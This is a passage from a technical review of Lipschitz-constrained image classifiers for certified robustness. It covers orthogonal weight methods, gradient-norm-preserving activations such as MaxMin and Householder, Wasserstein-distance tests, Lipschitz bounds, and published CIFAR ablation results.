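To find A, the optimiser computes Xᵀ∇, where ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and keeps only the skew-symmetric part. This removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink the weights. Hu and colleagues combine the update with a form of Adam. Their printed algorithm omits both the multiplication by Xᵀ and the square root in Adam's denominator. Without the multiplication by Xᵀ, A is generally not skew-symmetric and the update does not preserve orthogonality.

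Because A is small, the optimiser can approximate the exponential with the first few terms of its series. It uses I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is below 0.05, and adds more terms for larger updates. The shortest series stretches some directions by up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, so 5,000 steps could add up to 0.1%. To correct this, LipNeXt uses a singular value decomposition once per epoch to replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this step, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

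The method works only for matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one pixel, which preserves length and has no weights to constrain.

### Placing the activation and initialising

The activation goes between linear layers, with none after the last. The other parts of the network must also preserve the gradient's norm, which rules out several common components:

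- Batch normalisation rescales its inputs and can exceed the limit. Boissin and colleagues offer a version that subtracts the mean but leaves the scale alone.
- Max-pooling passes the gradient to only one input in each window and narrows the layer. Li and colleagues use invertible downsampling, which moves each 2-by-2 block of pixels into four channels and loses nothing.
- Zero padding is incompatible with orthogonal convolutions larger than one pixel, so Li and colleagues use padding that wraps around the image.

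A residual connection that averages a layer's input with its output is 1-Lipschitz, but the two gradients can cancel where the layer reverses a direction. Li and colleagues concluded that a residual connection can preserve the gradient's norm only if the block is the identity plus a constant. This is true of such averages but not of every residual design. For example, the residual layer x − 2w·ReLU(wᵀx) can reproduce MaxMin, which preserves the norm. A simpler option, available in Orthogonium, is to apply the block to half the channels and pass the other half through unchanged.

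The weights should start orthonormal. If each update is a small rotation, as in LipNeXt, the determinant of a square weight matrix keeps its initial sign throughout training.

### Training for margin

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has little effect once the correct class scores well above the others, although a larger margin between them would give a larger certified radius. Li and colleagues used a hinge loss, which penalises the network on each image until the margin reaches a target. Their CIFAR-10 target of 0.7071 corresponds to a certified radius of 0.5, about 3.5 times the test radius of 36/255.

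Another option is to divide the scores by a temperature t before applying cross-entropy. If the correct class leads the only other class by 0.5, the gradient of the loss with respect to this margin has 38% of its maximum size at t = 1, but less than 1% at t = 0.1. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy. Multiplying the network's output by K has the same effect as dividing the temperature by K, apart from the overall size of the loss.

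Singla and colleagues subtract a multiple of the certified radius from the loss for correctly classified images. They also keep each row of the last layer at length one but no longer require the rows to be perpendicular. With perpendicular rows, changing the row for one class can force changes in the others, which they argue is a particular problem with many classes. To certify an image, they divide the predicted class's lead over each other class by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows. For a 15-layer MaxMin network on CIFAR-100, this raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they saw no significant gain.

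After training, extra Björck iterations raise the remaining small singular values, which slightly changes the function the network computes. Accuracy and certificates should therefore be computed on the network with the updated matrices. Storing these matrices avoids repeating the iterations at inference, so a fully connected network then runs as fast as one without constraints.

### Large groups and changes of width

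FullSort's training difficulty shows in its ordinary test error. On MNIST with orthonormal weights, Anil and colleagues measured 1.25% for MaxMin, 1.43% for GroupSort with groups of four, and 2.06% for FullSort. FullSort did even worse without any constraint, at 3.53% against 1.47% for MaxMin, so the weight constraint is not the cause.

A layer with more outputs than inputs can reduce the gradient's norm even when its weight matrix has orthonormal columns. For example, the weight matrix (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ maps one input to two outputs. Backpropagation through this layer preserves the norm of the gradient (0.6, 0.8) but maps the gradient (0.8, −0.6) to zero.

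This can matter a lot at the start of an image classifier, where turning a 32-by-32 colour image into 64 channels of the same size increases the number of values from 3,072 to 65,536. A gradient in a random direction would keep only about 22% of its length when backpropagated through this step. Training can align the gradient with the directions that survive, so it may shrink much less in practice, but orthonormality alone does not guarantee this. Singla and Feizi's layers add channels by padding with zeros, with the same effect. Invertible downsampling avoids the problem by adding channels only as it removes pixels.

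### Numerical error

Small errors in each layer multiply. In the networks of Singla and colleagues, each convolution may exceed the limit by 2.42 × 10⁻⁶. Over 40 layers the constant is at most

(1 + 2.42 × 10⁻⁶)⁴⁰ ≈ 1.0001,

which changes a certified radius by about 0.01%. Larger tolerances matter more. Boissin and colleagues' tests accept errors in the singular values of between 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻³, depending on the method. Forty layers that each exceed the limit by 5 × 10⁻³ could have a combined constant of 1.22.

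Low precision can cause errors of similar size. Rounding a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 moves its singular values by roughly 0.2%. A 32-block LipNeXt multiplies by 64 such matrices, so the product of their norms could reach about 1.15 in the worst case. The actual Lipschitz constant is probably much closer to one, because the directions one matrix stretches are unlikely to line up with those the next one stretches. But the certificate requires an upper bound, and Brau and colleagues warn that its validity depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Orthogonalising the final weights and certifying in higher precision would reduce the error.

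LipNeXt trains stably in bfloat16. Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet, an earlier design that estimates each block's norm by power iteration, occasionally overflowed in bfloat16 on ImageNet and needed 32-bit numbers.

Programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Boissin and colleagues report that the original Householder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2 and so had a Lipschitz constant of √2. Ten such layers could raise the network's constant to 32. The published formula has an orthogonal Jacobian at every angle, so the fault must be in an implementation. Adding the factor to a correct implementation would divide the gradient norm by √2 at every layer. Anyone reusing the code should therefore check its Jacobian first.

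### Very deep networks

A network that preserves gradient norm can still be hard to train when it is deep. The MaxMin networks of Singla and colleagues were most accurate on CIFAR-10 at 20 layers and clearly worse at 40. Numerical error and any loss of gradient in layers that keep their width are both too small to explain this drop in accuracy.

Two comparisons suggest that optimisation difficulties contribute to the loss of accuracy in deep networks. Learning the Householder angles recovered about half of the certified accuracy lost at 40 layers, although it adds few functions, if any, to those MaxMin networks can compute. Singla and Feizi found that their convolutions beat BCOP by at least ten percentage points in networks of 30 or more layers, a much larger gap than at 20 layers. Both methods give nearly orthogonal layers, so the parameterisation of the weights seems to matter more as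 depth grows, though BCOP's more limited set of kernels may also contribute to the gap.

One possible mechanism is that gradients keep their length but point in inconsistent directions. Two similar images on opposite sides of a crease receive gradients that differ by a reflection. More layers put more creases between them, so their gradients may increasingly cancel when training averages over a batch. None of these comparisons tests this mechanism directly.

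LipNeXt largely avoids this decline. On 400 ImageNet classes, with the width fixed at 2,048, Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 26.2% with 32 layers to 26.9% with 64, then stayed almost level at 26.8% with 128. When they instead fixed the number of parameters at one billion, 32 layers worked best. LipNeXt differs from the earlier networks in its optimiser, activation and spatial mixing, so it is unclear which change helped.

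### Settings in published work

| Choice | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Björck iteration | Scale first, 2–3 iterations in training, at least 15 at the end | Anil and colleagues |
| Exponential convolution | 12 terms, norm at most 1.8 | Singla and Feizi |
| Manifold updates | Learning rate around 10⁻³, exact orthogonalisation once per epoch | Hu and colleagues |
| Activation | MaxMin, or Householder with every θ starting at π/2 | Singla and colleagues |
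| Activation in LipNeXt | β-Abs with β = 0.75 | Hu and colleagues |
| Padding and downsampling | Wrap-around padding, invertible downsampling | Li and colleagues |
| Hinge margin | 2.12 on MNIST, 0.7071 on CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues |
| Schedule for CIFAR | 200 epochs, learning rate 0.1, divided by ten after epochs 100 and 150 | Singla and colleagues |
| Weight of the radius term in the loss | 0.1 with the results, 0.5 in the general settings | Singla and colleagues |
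| Test of the final layers | Singular values within 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³ of one | Boissin and colleagues |

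## Checking whether a trained network uses its permitted slope

Orthonormal weights and a sorting activation make a steep network possible, but training can still produce one whose slope stays well below the limit. Clean accuracy does not reveal this. One check is to train the same architecture on a task that requires full slope and has a known best score. Another is to measure a finished classifier's slope at many inputs and compare it with an upper bound.

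### A task with a known answer

The task uses the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance that the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. By a theorem of Leonid Kantorovich, it also equals

W(P, Q) = the maximum, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, of (mean of f on P) − (mean of f on Q).

One half of the theorem follows directly from the Lipschitz condition. If a grain travels from y to x and f is 1-Lipschitz, then f(x) − f(y) is at most the distance the grain travels. Averaging over all the grains shows that the two means of f differ by at most the average distance travelled.

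Anil and colleagues turned this into a test in 2019. They chose two distributions with a known distance, trained a network to maximize the difference between its mean outputs on them, and compared that difference with the true distance.

In the simplest case, P has half its mass at −1 and half at 1, and Q has all its mass at 0. All of P's mass has to travel a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The function |x| has a mean of 1 on P and 0 on Q, so the difference between its means equals this distance. Any 1-Lipschitz function that achieves the same difference must rise at slope one from 0 to both sides, so between −1 and 1 it equals |x| plus a constant. Under the spectral-norm limit, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can achieve a difference of at most 1/2, the same as |x|/2.

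### Fitting cones

The cone-fitting task described earlier is the same test in higher dimensions. The point stays at the centre and the rest of the mass spreads evenly over a sphere of radius one, so the distance is still 1. A network's score is its average slope along the straight lines between the centre and the surface, so a score of 0.49 means that it uses 49% of the permitted slope in the direction that matters. Anil and colleagues obtained these scores:

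| Inputs | Depth | ReLU | Maxout | MaxMin | FullSort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

With 512 inputs, four more layers raised MaxMin's score by 0.16 and ReLU's by 0.03. Maxout is a middle case because it sends the whole gradient back to the largest value in each group but also reduces the number of values. The next weight matrix then has to widen the layer again, which can lose part of the gradient.

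FullSort's perfect score, which surprised Anil and colleagues, may be due to how similar random points on the sphere become once their coordinates are sorted. The 512 coordinates of such a point behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve, so sorting them gives nearly the same list for every point, from about 0.13 down to about −0.13. A network with a single full sort can use this typical list as its output weights, and it then outputs 0 at the centre and more than 0.99 on average on the sphere. A single MaxMin layer used in the same way reaches only 0.56, because it sorts values only within pairs.

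At the point (1, 0, …, 0), which also lies on the sphere, this solution outputs about 0.13 instead of 1, so it is not really a cone. The trained networks may have found a different solution, but a score of 1.00 here does not prove that FullSort can easily fit any steep function.

In a two-dimensional version of the test, with three cones side by side, networks with activations that shrink the gradient learned flatter cones and sometimes also distorted their shape. Raising the permitted Lipschitz constant cannot fix the distortion, because the best functions for different constants differ only in scale.

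### Distances between real and generated images

The second set of experiments used images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network, the generator, to produce images that resemble real ones. Anil and colleagues trained one GAN on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, froze the generators, and estimated the distance between generated and real images with new three-layer networks of width 720. The true distance is unknown, but a 1-Lipschitz network can only underestimate it, apart from sampling error, so a higher estimate is better.

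| Activation | MNIST, spectral normalisation | MNIST, Björck | CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10, Björck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| Maxout | 1.20 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 1.76 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| GroupSort, groups of 4 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| GroupSort, groups of 9 | 1.70 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 2.23 |

With Björck weights, replacing ReLU by MaxMin raised the estimate by about half on both datasets. The weight constraint also mattered, since on MNIST a ReLU network with Björck weights gave a slightly higher estimate than a MaxMin network with spectral normalisation.

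Larger groups usually helped, but on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, groups of nine scored lower (1.41) than groups of four (1.63). The cause must be optimisation, because spectral normalisation also permits orthonormal weights and therefore allows the network that scored 2.23. Training produced that network only with the Björck method.

*Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) compared more activations and measured the result on images not used in training. All the networks had orthonormal weights and a width of 1,024. The paper used a different MNIST generator, so its numbers are not comparable with those from 2019.

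| Activation | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.727 | 0.881 | 0.960 |
| Absolute value | 1.190 | 1.368 | 1.406 |
| GroupSort | 1.189 | 1.369 | 1.436 |
| Householder | 1.165 | 1.369 | 1.440 |

The three gradient-norm-preserving activations scored about the same, and ReLU scored much lower. Even with seven layers, ReLU scored lower than any of the others with three. GroupSort used groups of eight at depth 3 and pairs at the other depths, which fits the earlier finding that large groups mainly help shallow networks.

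The gap depends on the task. For random mixtures of bell-shaped distributions in 20 dimensions, ReLU networks reached 11.64, only 12% lower than the 13.25 reached by GroupSort networks. But the ReLU networks had 30 layers, while the GroupSort networks had ten.

### A harder benchmark

In *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) built a more demanding test with known answers. They took the pointwise minimum of up to 256 overlapping cones, which gives a function with slope one almost everywhere. Then they moved random points downhill along straight lines on which this function has slope one. The average distance moved is the Wasserstein distance between the original and moved points, and the function's gradient gives the correct direction at each point.

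None of the methods tested estimated the distance precisely in up to 128 dimensions, but FullSort networks with orthonormal weights recovered the direction of the gradient better than ReLU networks with spectral normalisation. In 128 dimensions, the ReLU networks' cosine similarity with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.37 for four cones and 0.09 for 256. FullSort did about as well as a gradient penalty, which discourages slopes other than one without forbidding them. Networks trained with the penalty had a similarity of 0.92 for four cones and 0.56 for 256.

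FullSort's success on a single cone therefore does not extend to complicated surfaces. The benchmark is weaker evidence about the activation itself, because Korotin and colleagues also changed the weight constraint and trained the FullSort networks for three times as many steps. They report only one run per method.

### Two measurements on a classifier

A classifier does not have to reach its full permitted slope at every input, so its slope should be measured at the images it classifies. For a network with ten outputs, ten backward passes give the whole Jacobian at an image, and the largest singular value of the Jacobian is the network's steepest slope there. Anil and colleagues measured this value for MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10. It was close to 10 for GroupSort but about 8 for ReLU.

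The smaller singular values also matter, because the certificate depends on the margin between two classes. The gradient of that margin is the transposed Jacobian times a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and the rest 0. This vector has length √2, so the gradient's length lies between √2 times the smallest singular value and √2 times the largest. The certificate uses 10√2 as the upper bound. In the GroupSort network, all singular values were between 9 and 10, so every margin used at least 90% of the permitted slope at the images measured. In the ReLU network, the singular values ranged from 4 to 8, so a margin could use as little as 40%.

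High singular values alone do not make a good classifier, because a linear network with orthonormal weights would have all of them at the limit. The second measurement therefore checks how nonlinear the network is by counting the ReLU units that are active on every training image. In the most extreme case described earlier, these were about 10% of the total. The equivalent for MaxMin would be to count the pairs that keep the same order on every image, since such a pair only applies a fixed permutation.

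### Semidefinite bounds for sorting activations

The largest norm among sampled Jacobians is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, since the network may be steeper elsewhere. The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound. If every layer preserves the gradient norm, the constant is exactly 1 and no estimate is needed, as *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* points out. But many researchers train MaxMin networks without weight constraints, and then the product can be far above the true constant.

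LipSDP, a method from 2019, finds a tighter upper bound by semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. For ReLU, it describes the activation by the inequality b(a − b) ≥ 0, where a is the change in a unit's input and b is the resulting change in its output. MaxMin violates this inequality when the input pair changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), because the first output rises from 1 to 2 while the first input stays the same, which gives b(a − b) = 1 × (0 − 1) = −1.

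One can rewrite MaxMin with ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

LipSDP then gives MaxMin a constant of √2 instead of 1. It treats the two ReLU units as independent, although one is active exactly when the other is not. This allows an impossible case in which raising x₁ by 1 raises both outputs by 1, an output change of length √2.

The 2024 extension rules out this case by using the fact that sorting never changes the sum of a group. Here the sum of the inputs rises by 1, but the sum of the outputs would rise by 2. The extension combines this constraint with the fact that sorting is 1-Lipschitz within each group. For Householder activations, the preserved quantity is the part of the input perpendicular to v instead of the sum.

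For a network with one hidden layer, the method looks for the smallest ρ for which some matrix T satisfies

W₂ᵀW₂ ≼ T and W₁ᵀTW₁ ≼ ρI,

where A ≼ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalues. The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ. For MaxMin, T assigns one weight to the sum of each pair and another to the difference. Giving all of them the weight ‖W₂‖² reproduces the product of the norms, so the new bound is never worse than the product.

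An example of the gain is the network that computes |x| by sorting (x, −x) and keeping the larger value. Its matrices are W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, 0), and the product of their norms is √2. Since x and −x add to zero, their sum can have as large a weight in T as necessary without raising ρ. The weight of their difference can then approach 1/2, and ρ approaches 1, the correct value.

The paper tests the method on MaxMin networks trained on MNIST without norm constraints. The sampled slopes are the largest among 200,000 random inputs.

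| Network | Largest sampled slope | Semidefinite bound | Product of norms | Time for semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 54 s |
| 2 layers, 128 units | 55.4 | 70.9 | 80.0 | 182 s |
| 5 layers, 64 units | 232 | 387 | 521 | 360 s |
| 8 layers, 256 units | 207 | 642 | 934 | 612 s |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536 | 24,271 | 74,167 | 300 s |

For shallow networks, the sampled slope and the semidefinite bound are close. With 18 layers, the bound is a third of the product, but the true constant could still be anywhere between 536 and 24,271. The method also applies to single scores in the maximum norm, where the product is a much looser bound. For the eight-layer network, the product is 1.1 billion and the semidefinite bound is 9,256.

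### Exact values for very small networks

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes the exact Lipschitz constant of networks with piecewise linear activations, including GroupSort. The algorithm divides the input space into smaller and smaller regions until the network is linear on each, and discards regions that cannot contain the steepest slope. The table shows results for MaxMin networks with two hidden layers, trained without norm constraints to predict the age of abalone or the quality of wine.

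| Network | Exact constant | Semidefinite bound | Product of norms | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 units per layer | 4.49 | 8.83 | 10.41 | 358 s |
| Wine, 12 units per layer | 2.79 | 2.87 | 3.78 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, 24 units per layer | 4.23 | 4.70 | 6.10 | 377 s |

The semidefinite bound was close for wine but almost twice the true value for abalone. A certificate based on the product would give the abalone network a radius 2.3 times smaller than its true constant allows.

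Splittgerber also trained unconstrained networks to fit |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Over 20 runs, the networks' exact Lipschitz constant averaged 1.15 with ReLU and 1.01 with GroupSort, while the product of the layers' norms averaged 3.12 and 1.62. Both kinds of network therefore learned about the right slope, but the product of norms overestimated the constant far more for ReLU.

Exact computation quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. For a MaxMin network with only 44 hidden units in three layers, the algorithm had not finished after 24 hours. Restricting the inputs to a small region reduces the computation time. For the larger wine network, limiting every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 cut the time from about six minutes to five seconds and lowered the Lipschitz constant from 4.23 to 3.32. A certificate can use the smaller value as long as the perturbed input stays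 inside that region.

Comparison with the exact values also revealed numerical failures in semidefinite programming. For one ReLU network, the solver returned an upper bound of 5,895, although the true constant was 10,802. Sampling Jacobians can quickly reveal such errors, since any sampled slope above the reported bound proves the bound wrong.

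## How much certified accuracy the activation adds

An activation that preserves the gradient's norm lets a network use more of its permitted slope, but a steeper network certifies more images only if its predictions stay as good. Measuring the gain in certified accuracy requires experiments that change only the activation. When such experiments replace MaxMin with another gradient-norm-preserving activation, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 usually changes by less than one percentage point, except in very deep networks. The evidence on replacing ReLU is less direct.

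### ReLU against MaxMin

The main robustness experiments on BCOP and the Cayley transform all use MaxMin as the activation and compare ways of constraining the convolutions. Li and colleagues write that they chose MaxMin because it worked best in practice, and *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) reports that MaxMin was more effective than ReLU. Neither paper gives figures where it explains this choice.

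Li and colleagues compared the two activations on the Wasserstein task described earlier, with a GAN trained on STL-10, a set of colour photographs. They used five-layer convolutional networks and chose the learning rate separately for each activation. The table shows means and standard deviations over repeated runs. Higher estimates are again better.

| Constraint on the convolutions | ReLU | MaxMin | Gain from MaxMin |
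|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 7.06 ± 0.72 | 7.39 ± 0.31 | 5% |
| Orthogonal reshaped kernel | 7.82 ± 0.21 | 8.95 ± 0.12 | 14% |
| BCOP | 8.28 ± 0.19 | 9.91 ± 0.11 | 20% |

The method in the middle row reshapes the kernel into a matrix and makes that matrix orthogonal, which limits the convolution's norm but does not make the convolution orthogonal. MaxMin helped more when the convolutions preserved more of the gradient norm. With spectral normalisation, its advantage was smaller than the variation between runs. This pattern makes sense because an activation cannot restore gradient norm lost in the linear layers.

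A 20% gain on the Wasserstein task does not translate directly into certified accuracy, because that task rewards steepness everywhere, while a classifier needs it only near its decision boundary. The MNIST classifiers described earlier allow a rough estimate. Their steepest slope was about 8 of a permitted 10 with ReLU and close to 10 with GroupSort. If a ReLU network made the same predictions as a MaxMin network, but with every margin a fifth smaller, it would certify at radius 36/255 only the images that the MaxMin network certifies at 45/255.

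Singla and colleagues report certified accuracies of 61.87% at 36/255 and 45.79% at 72/255 for a 20-layer MaxMin network on CIFAR-10. Interpolating gives about 57.9% at 45/255, four percentage points below the figure at 36/255. The real loss from using ReLU could be smaller if training made the network steeper where it matters, or larger if ReLU also made the predictions worse.

Slope alone does not determine certified accuracy, however. Trockman and Kolter trained the same seven-layer MaxMin network on CIFAR-10 with different convolutions and searched for the steepest slope around the images. With Cayley convolutions, they found a slope of 0.74 and a certified accuracy of 59.16% at a radius of 36/255. Spectral normalisation gave a similar slope, 0.72, but a certified accuracy of only 55.71%. The reshaped-kernel method gave a lower slope than spectral normalisation, 0.67, but a higher certified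 accuracy, 57.50%.

### Learned angles on CIFAR-10

Singla and colleagues isolate the effect of the activation better. They trained convolutional networks of 5 to 40 layers with the skew orthogonal convolutions of Singla and Feizi, once with MaxMin and once with the Householder activation, which learns one reflection angle for each pair of channels. The table gives the accuracy with MaxMin in per cent and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from using Householder instead.

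| Layers | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.78 (+0.52) | 59.18 (+0.94) | 42.01 (+1.19) | 27.09 (+0.30) |
| 10 | 76.45 (+0.41) | 60.86 (+0.66) | 44.15 (+0.76) | 29.15 (+0.75) |
| 15 | 76.68 (+0.73) | 61.36 (+0.56) | 44.28 (+1.32) | 29.66 (+1.44) |
| 20 | 76.90 (+0.09) | 61.87 (−0.11) | 45.79 (−0.20) | 31.08 (−0.09) |
| 25 | 75.24 (+1.13) | 60.17 (+1.33) | 43.55 (+1.17) | 28.60 (+1.23) |
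| 30 | 74.51 (+0.74) | 59.06 (+0.84) | 42.46 (+1.39) | 28.05 (+1.30) |
| 35 | 73.73 (+1.71) | 58.50 (+2.55) | 41.75 (+3.63) | 27.20 (+3.65) |
| 40 | 71.63 (+1.61) | 54.39 (+3.73) | 37.92 (+4.32) | 24.13 (+4.35) |

In networks of up to 30 layers, the average gain at 36/255 is 0.7 percentage points. The gain is much larger in the two deepest networks. At 40 layers, certified accuracy rises from 54.39% to 58.12%.

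When the depth can be chosen freely, however, Householder adds almost no certified accuracy over MaxMin. At 36/255, the best MaxMin network reaches 61.87% with 20 layers, and the best Householder network reaches 61.92% with 15. At 108/255, the best results are 31.08% for MaxMin and 31.10% for Householder. The learned angle mainly reduces the accuracy lost when a network is too deep.

Singla and colleagues report a single run for each setting. Trockman and Kolter trained their Cayley network five times, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 had a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points. If the networks of Singla and colleagues vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points. Most of the individual gains in networks of up to 30 layers would then be too small to distinguish from chance.

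The comparisons are more convincing taken together. When a similar set of experiments on CIFAR-100 is included, the Householder activation had higher certified accuracy at 36/255 in 15 of 16 comparisons. If the two activations were equally good and the runs independent, a result this one-sided would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The Householder activation therefore probably has a small real advantage.

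The large gain at 40 layers is harder to attribute to the activation. Changing only the last layer's constraint, while keeping MaxMin, raised certified accuracy at 36/255 to 58.27%, slightly more than the learned angles did. The Householder activation of order two, which has four linear regions per pair instead of two, reached only 54.96%. It can come arbitrarily close to the ordinary Householder activation by shrinking one region to nothing, so its lower result must come from training. Training at this depth seems fragile enough that several unrelated changes can shift certified accuracy by three or four points.

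How the convolution is built matters far more in deep networks. The next table gives certified accuracies in per cent at 36/255 for networks that all use MaxMin.

| Layers | BCOP | Cayley | Skew orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.01 | 55.92 | 59.18 |
| 10 | 58.48 | 57.99 | 60.86 |
| 20 | 52.10 | 51.88 | 61.87 |
| 30 | 43.39 | 38.68 | 59.06 |
| 40 | 38.86 | 27.90 | 54.39 |

The gap between the best and worst of the three methods grows from at most 3.3 points at five layers to 26.5 points at 40 layers. The 40-layer gap is about seven times the gain from learned angles.

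### Certificate regularisation

Singla and colleagues also trained the Householder networks with certificate regularisation, the loss term described earlier that rewards a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 4.25 to 5.09 percentage points at every depth, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.63 to 1.19 points. At this radius it helped more than changing the activation did, even at 40 layers. At 36/255 it raised certified accuracy by only 0.25 to 1.05 points.

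The effect depends on the weight of the new term. In a test on 5,000 held-out images with a five-layer network, Singla and colleagues obtained these results:

| Weight | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.82% | 26.92% |
| 0.1 | 75.58% | 28.04% |
| 0.5 | 75.30% | 31.88% |
| 1.0 | 73.86% | 34.60% |

Singla and colleagues almost certainly used a weight of 0.5 for their main results, rather than 0.1, the other published value. Those results show a gain of 4.99 points for the five-layer network. In this test on held-out images, a weight of 0.5 gave a gain of 4.96 points, while 0.1 gave only 1.12. A weight of 0.5 is therefore a sensible starting point for reproducing the main results.

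### CIFAR-100 and the last layer

On CIFAR-100, the largest improvement comes from last-layer normalisation, which keeps the last layer's rows at length one without keeping them perpendicular. The next table gives certified accuracy in per cent at a radius of 36/255. Singla and colleagues added their three changes one after another, so each column includes the changes to its left.

| Layers | MaxMin | Last-layer normalisation | Householder | Certificate regularisation |
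|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.86 | 31.93 | 32.64 | 32.99 |
| 10 | 29.39 | 33.32 | 34.30 | 34.53 |
| 15 | 28.81 | 33.52 | 33.97 | 34.54 |
| 20 | 29.34 | 33.48 | 34.22 | 34.77 |
| 25 | 28.59 | 32.87 | 34.00 | 34.09 |
| 30 | 28.74 | 32.82 | 33.72 | 34.17 |
| 35 | 28.34 | 32.10 | 32.80 | 33.64 |
| 40 | 28.00 | 29.71 | 32.79 | 32.57 |

The paper's text reports a gain of at least 4.46 points at every depth after the Householder step, measured against the plain MaxMin network. Most of this gain comes from last-layer normalisation. The activation itself added 0.45 to 1.13 points, except at 40 layers, where it added 3.08. Its effect on clean accuracy ranged from zero at 15 layers to 2.90 points at 40. Its effect on certified accuracy at radius 108/255 ranged from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 2.08.

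With last-layer normalisation, the gain shrinks less when each activation is compared at its best depth. The best MaxMin network reaches 33.52% certified accuracy and the best network with learned angles reaches 34.30%, a difference of 0.78 points.

The results at 40 layers again look unreliable. Last-layer normalisation helped least at this depth on CIFAR-100 (1.71 points) but most on CIFAR-10 (3.88 points). Nothing about the method explains why extra depth should have opposite effects on the two datasets, and repeated runs might show that much of the difference is due to chance.

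Later comparisons can hide these contributions. *LipNeXt*, by Hu and colleagues, lists a baseline called SOC-20, named after the skew orthogonal convolution and its 20 layers. Its certified accuracies at 36/255 are 62.6% on CIFAR-10 and 34.8% on CIFAR-100. These figures, like those for clean accuracy and the other radii, match the 20-layer networks of Singla and colleagues with every change included. The baseline therefore includes learned angles and certificate regularisation, and on CIFAR-100 last-layer normalisation as well. The same network with plain MaxMin certifies 29.34% on CIFAR-100, so crediting the 34.8% to the convolution alone would overstate its performance by more than five points.

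### Fixed reflections in LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues tested the activation in a much stronger network, a LipNeXt with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels. They trained it with either MaxMin or β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second.

| Activation | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4, 56.9 | 72.7, 43.5 | 58.0, 31.2 | 42.6, 21.4 |
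| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6, 57.1 | 72.9, 43.8 | 58.3, 31.5 | 42.9, 21.7 |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0, 57.4 | 73.2, 44.1 | 58.8, 31.9 | 43.3, 22.2 |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3, 56.5 | 72.5, 43.2 | 58.1, 31.0 | 42.3, 20.8 |

The default, β = 0.75, beats MaxMin by 0.5 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 on CIFAR-100. It is also the best choice in all eight comparisons. This is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the four accuracies on each dataset come from the same trained network. The table also reports no repeated runs.

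A rotation converts MaxMin into β-Abs with β = 0.5, so the two should perform almost equally, but they differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points throughout. This gap could be chance or a small effect of the coordinates on training. The default's advantage over MaxMin is only about twice this gap.

Hu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy at β = 1 to the loss of channels that can pass through unchanged. All four activations preserve the gradient's norm, and the table has no row for ReLU. The experiment therefore shows that the choice among norm-preserving activations matters little, but it doesn't measure what they gain over ReLU.

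Other parts of the same network affect certified accuracy more than the activation does. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, it falls from 73.2% to 72.4% without the optimiser's averaging over recent steps, to 72.1% without the learned position values, and to 53.6% without the shifts that mix neighbouring pixels.

### Scale, data and loss

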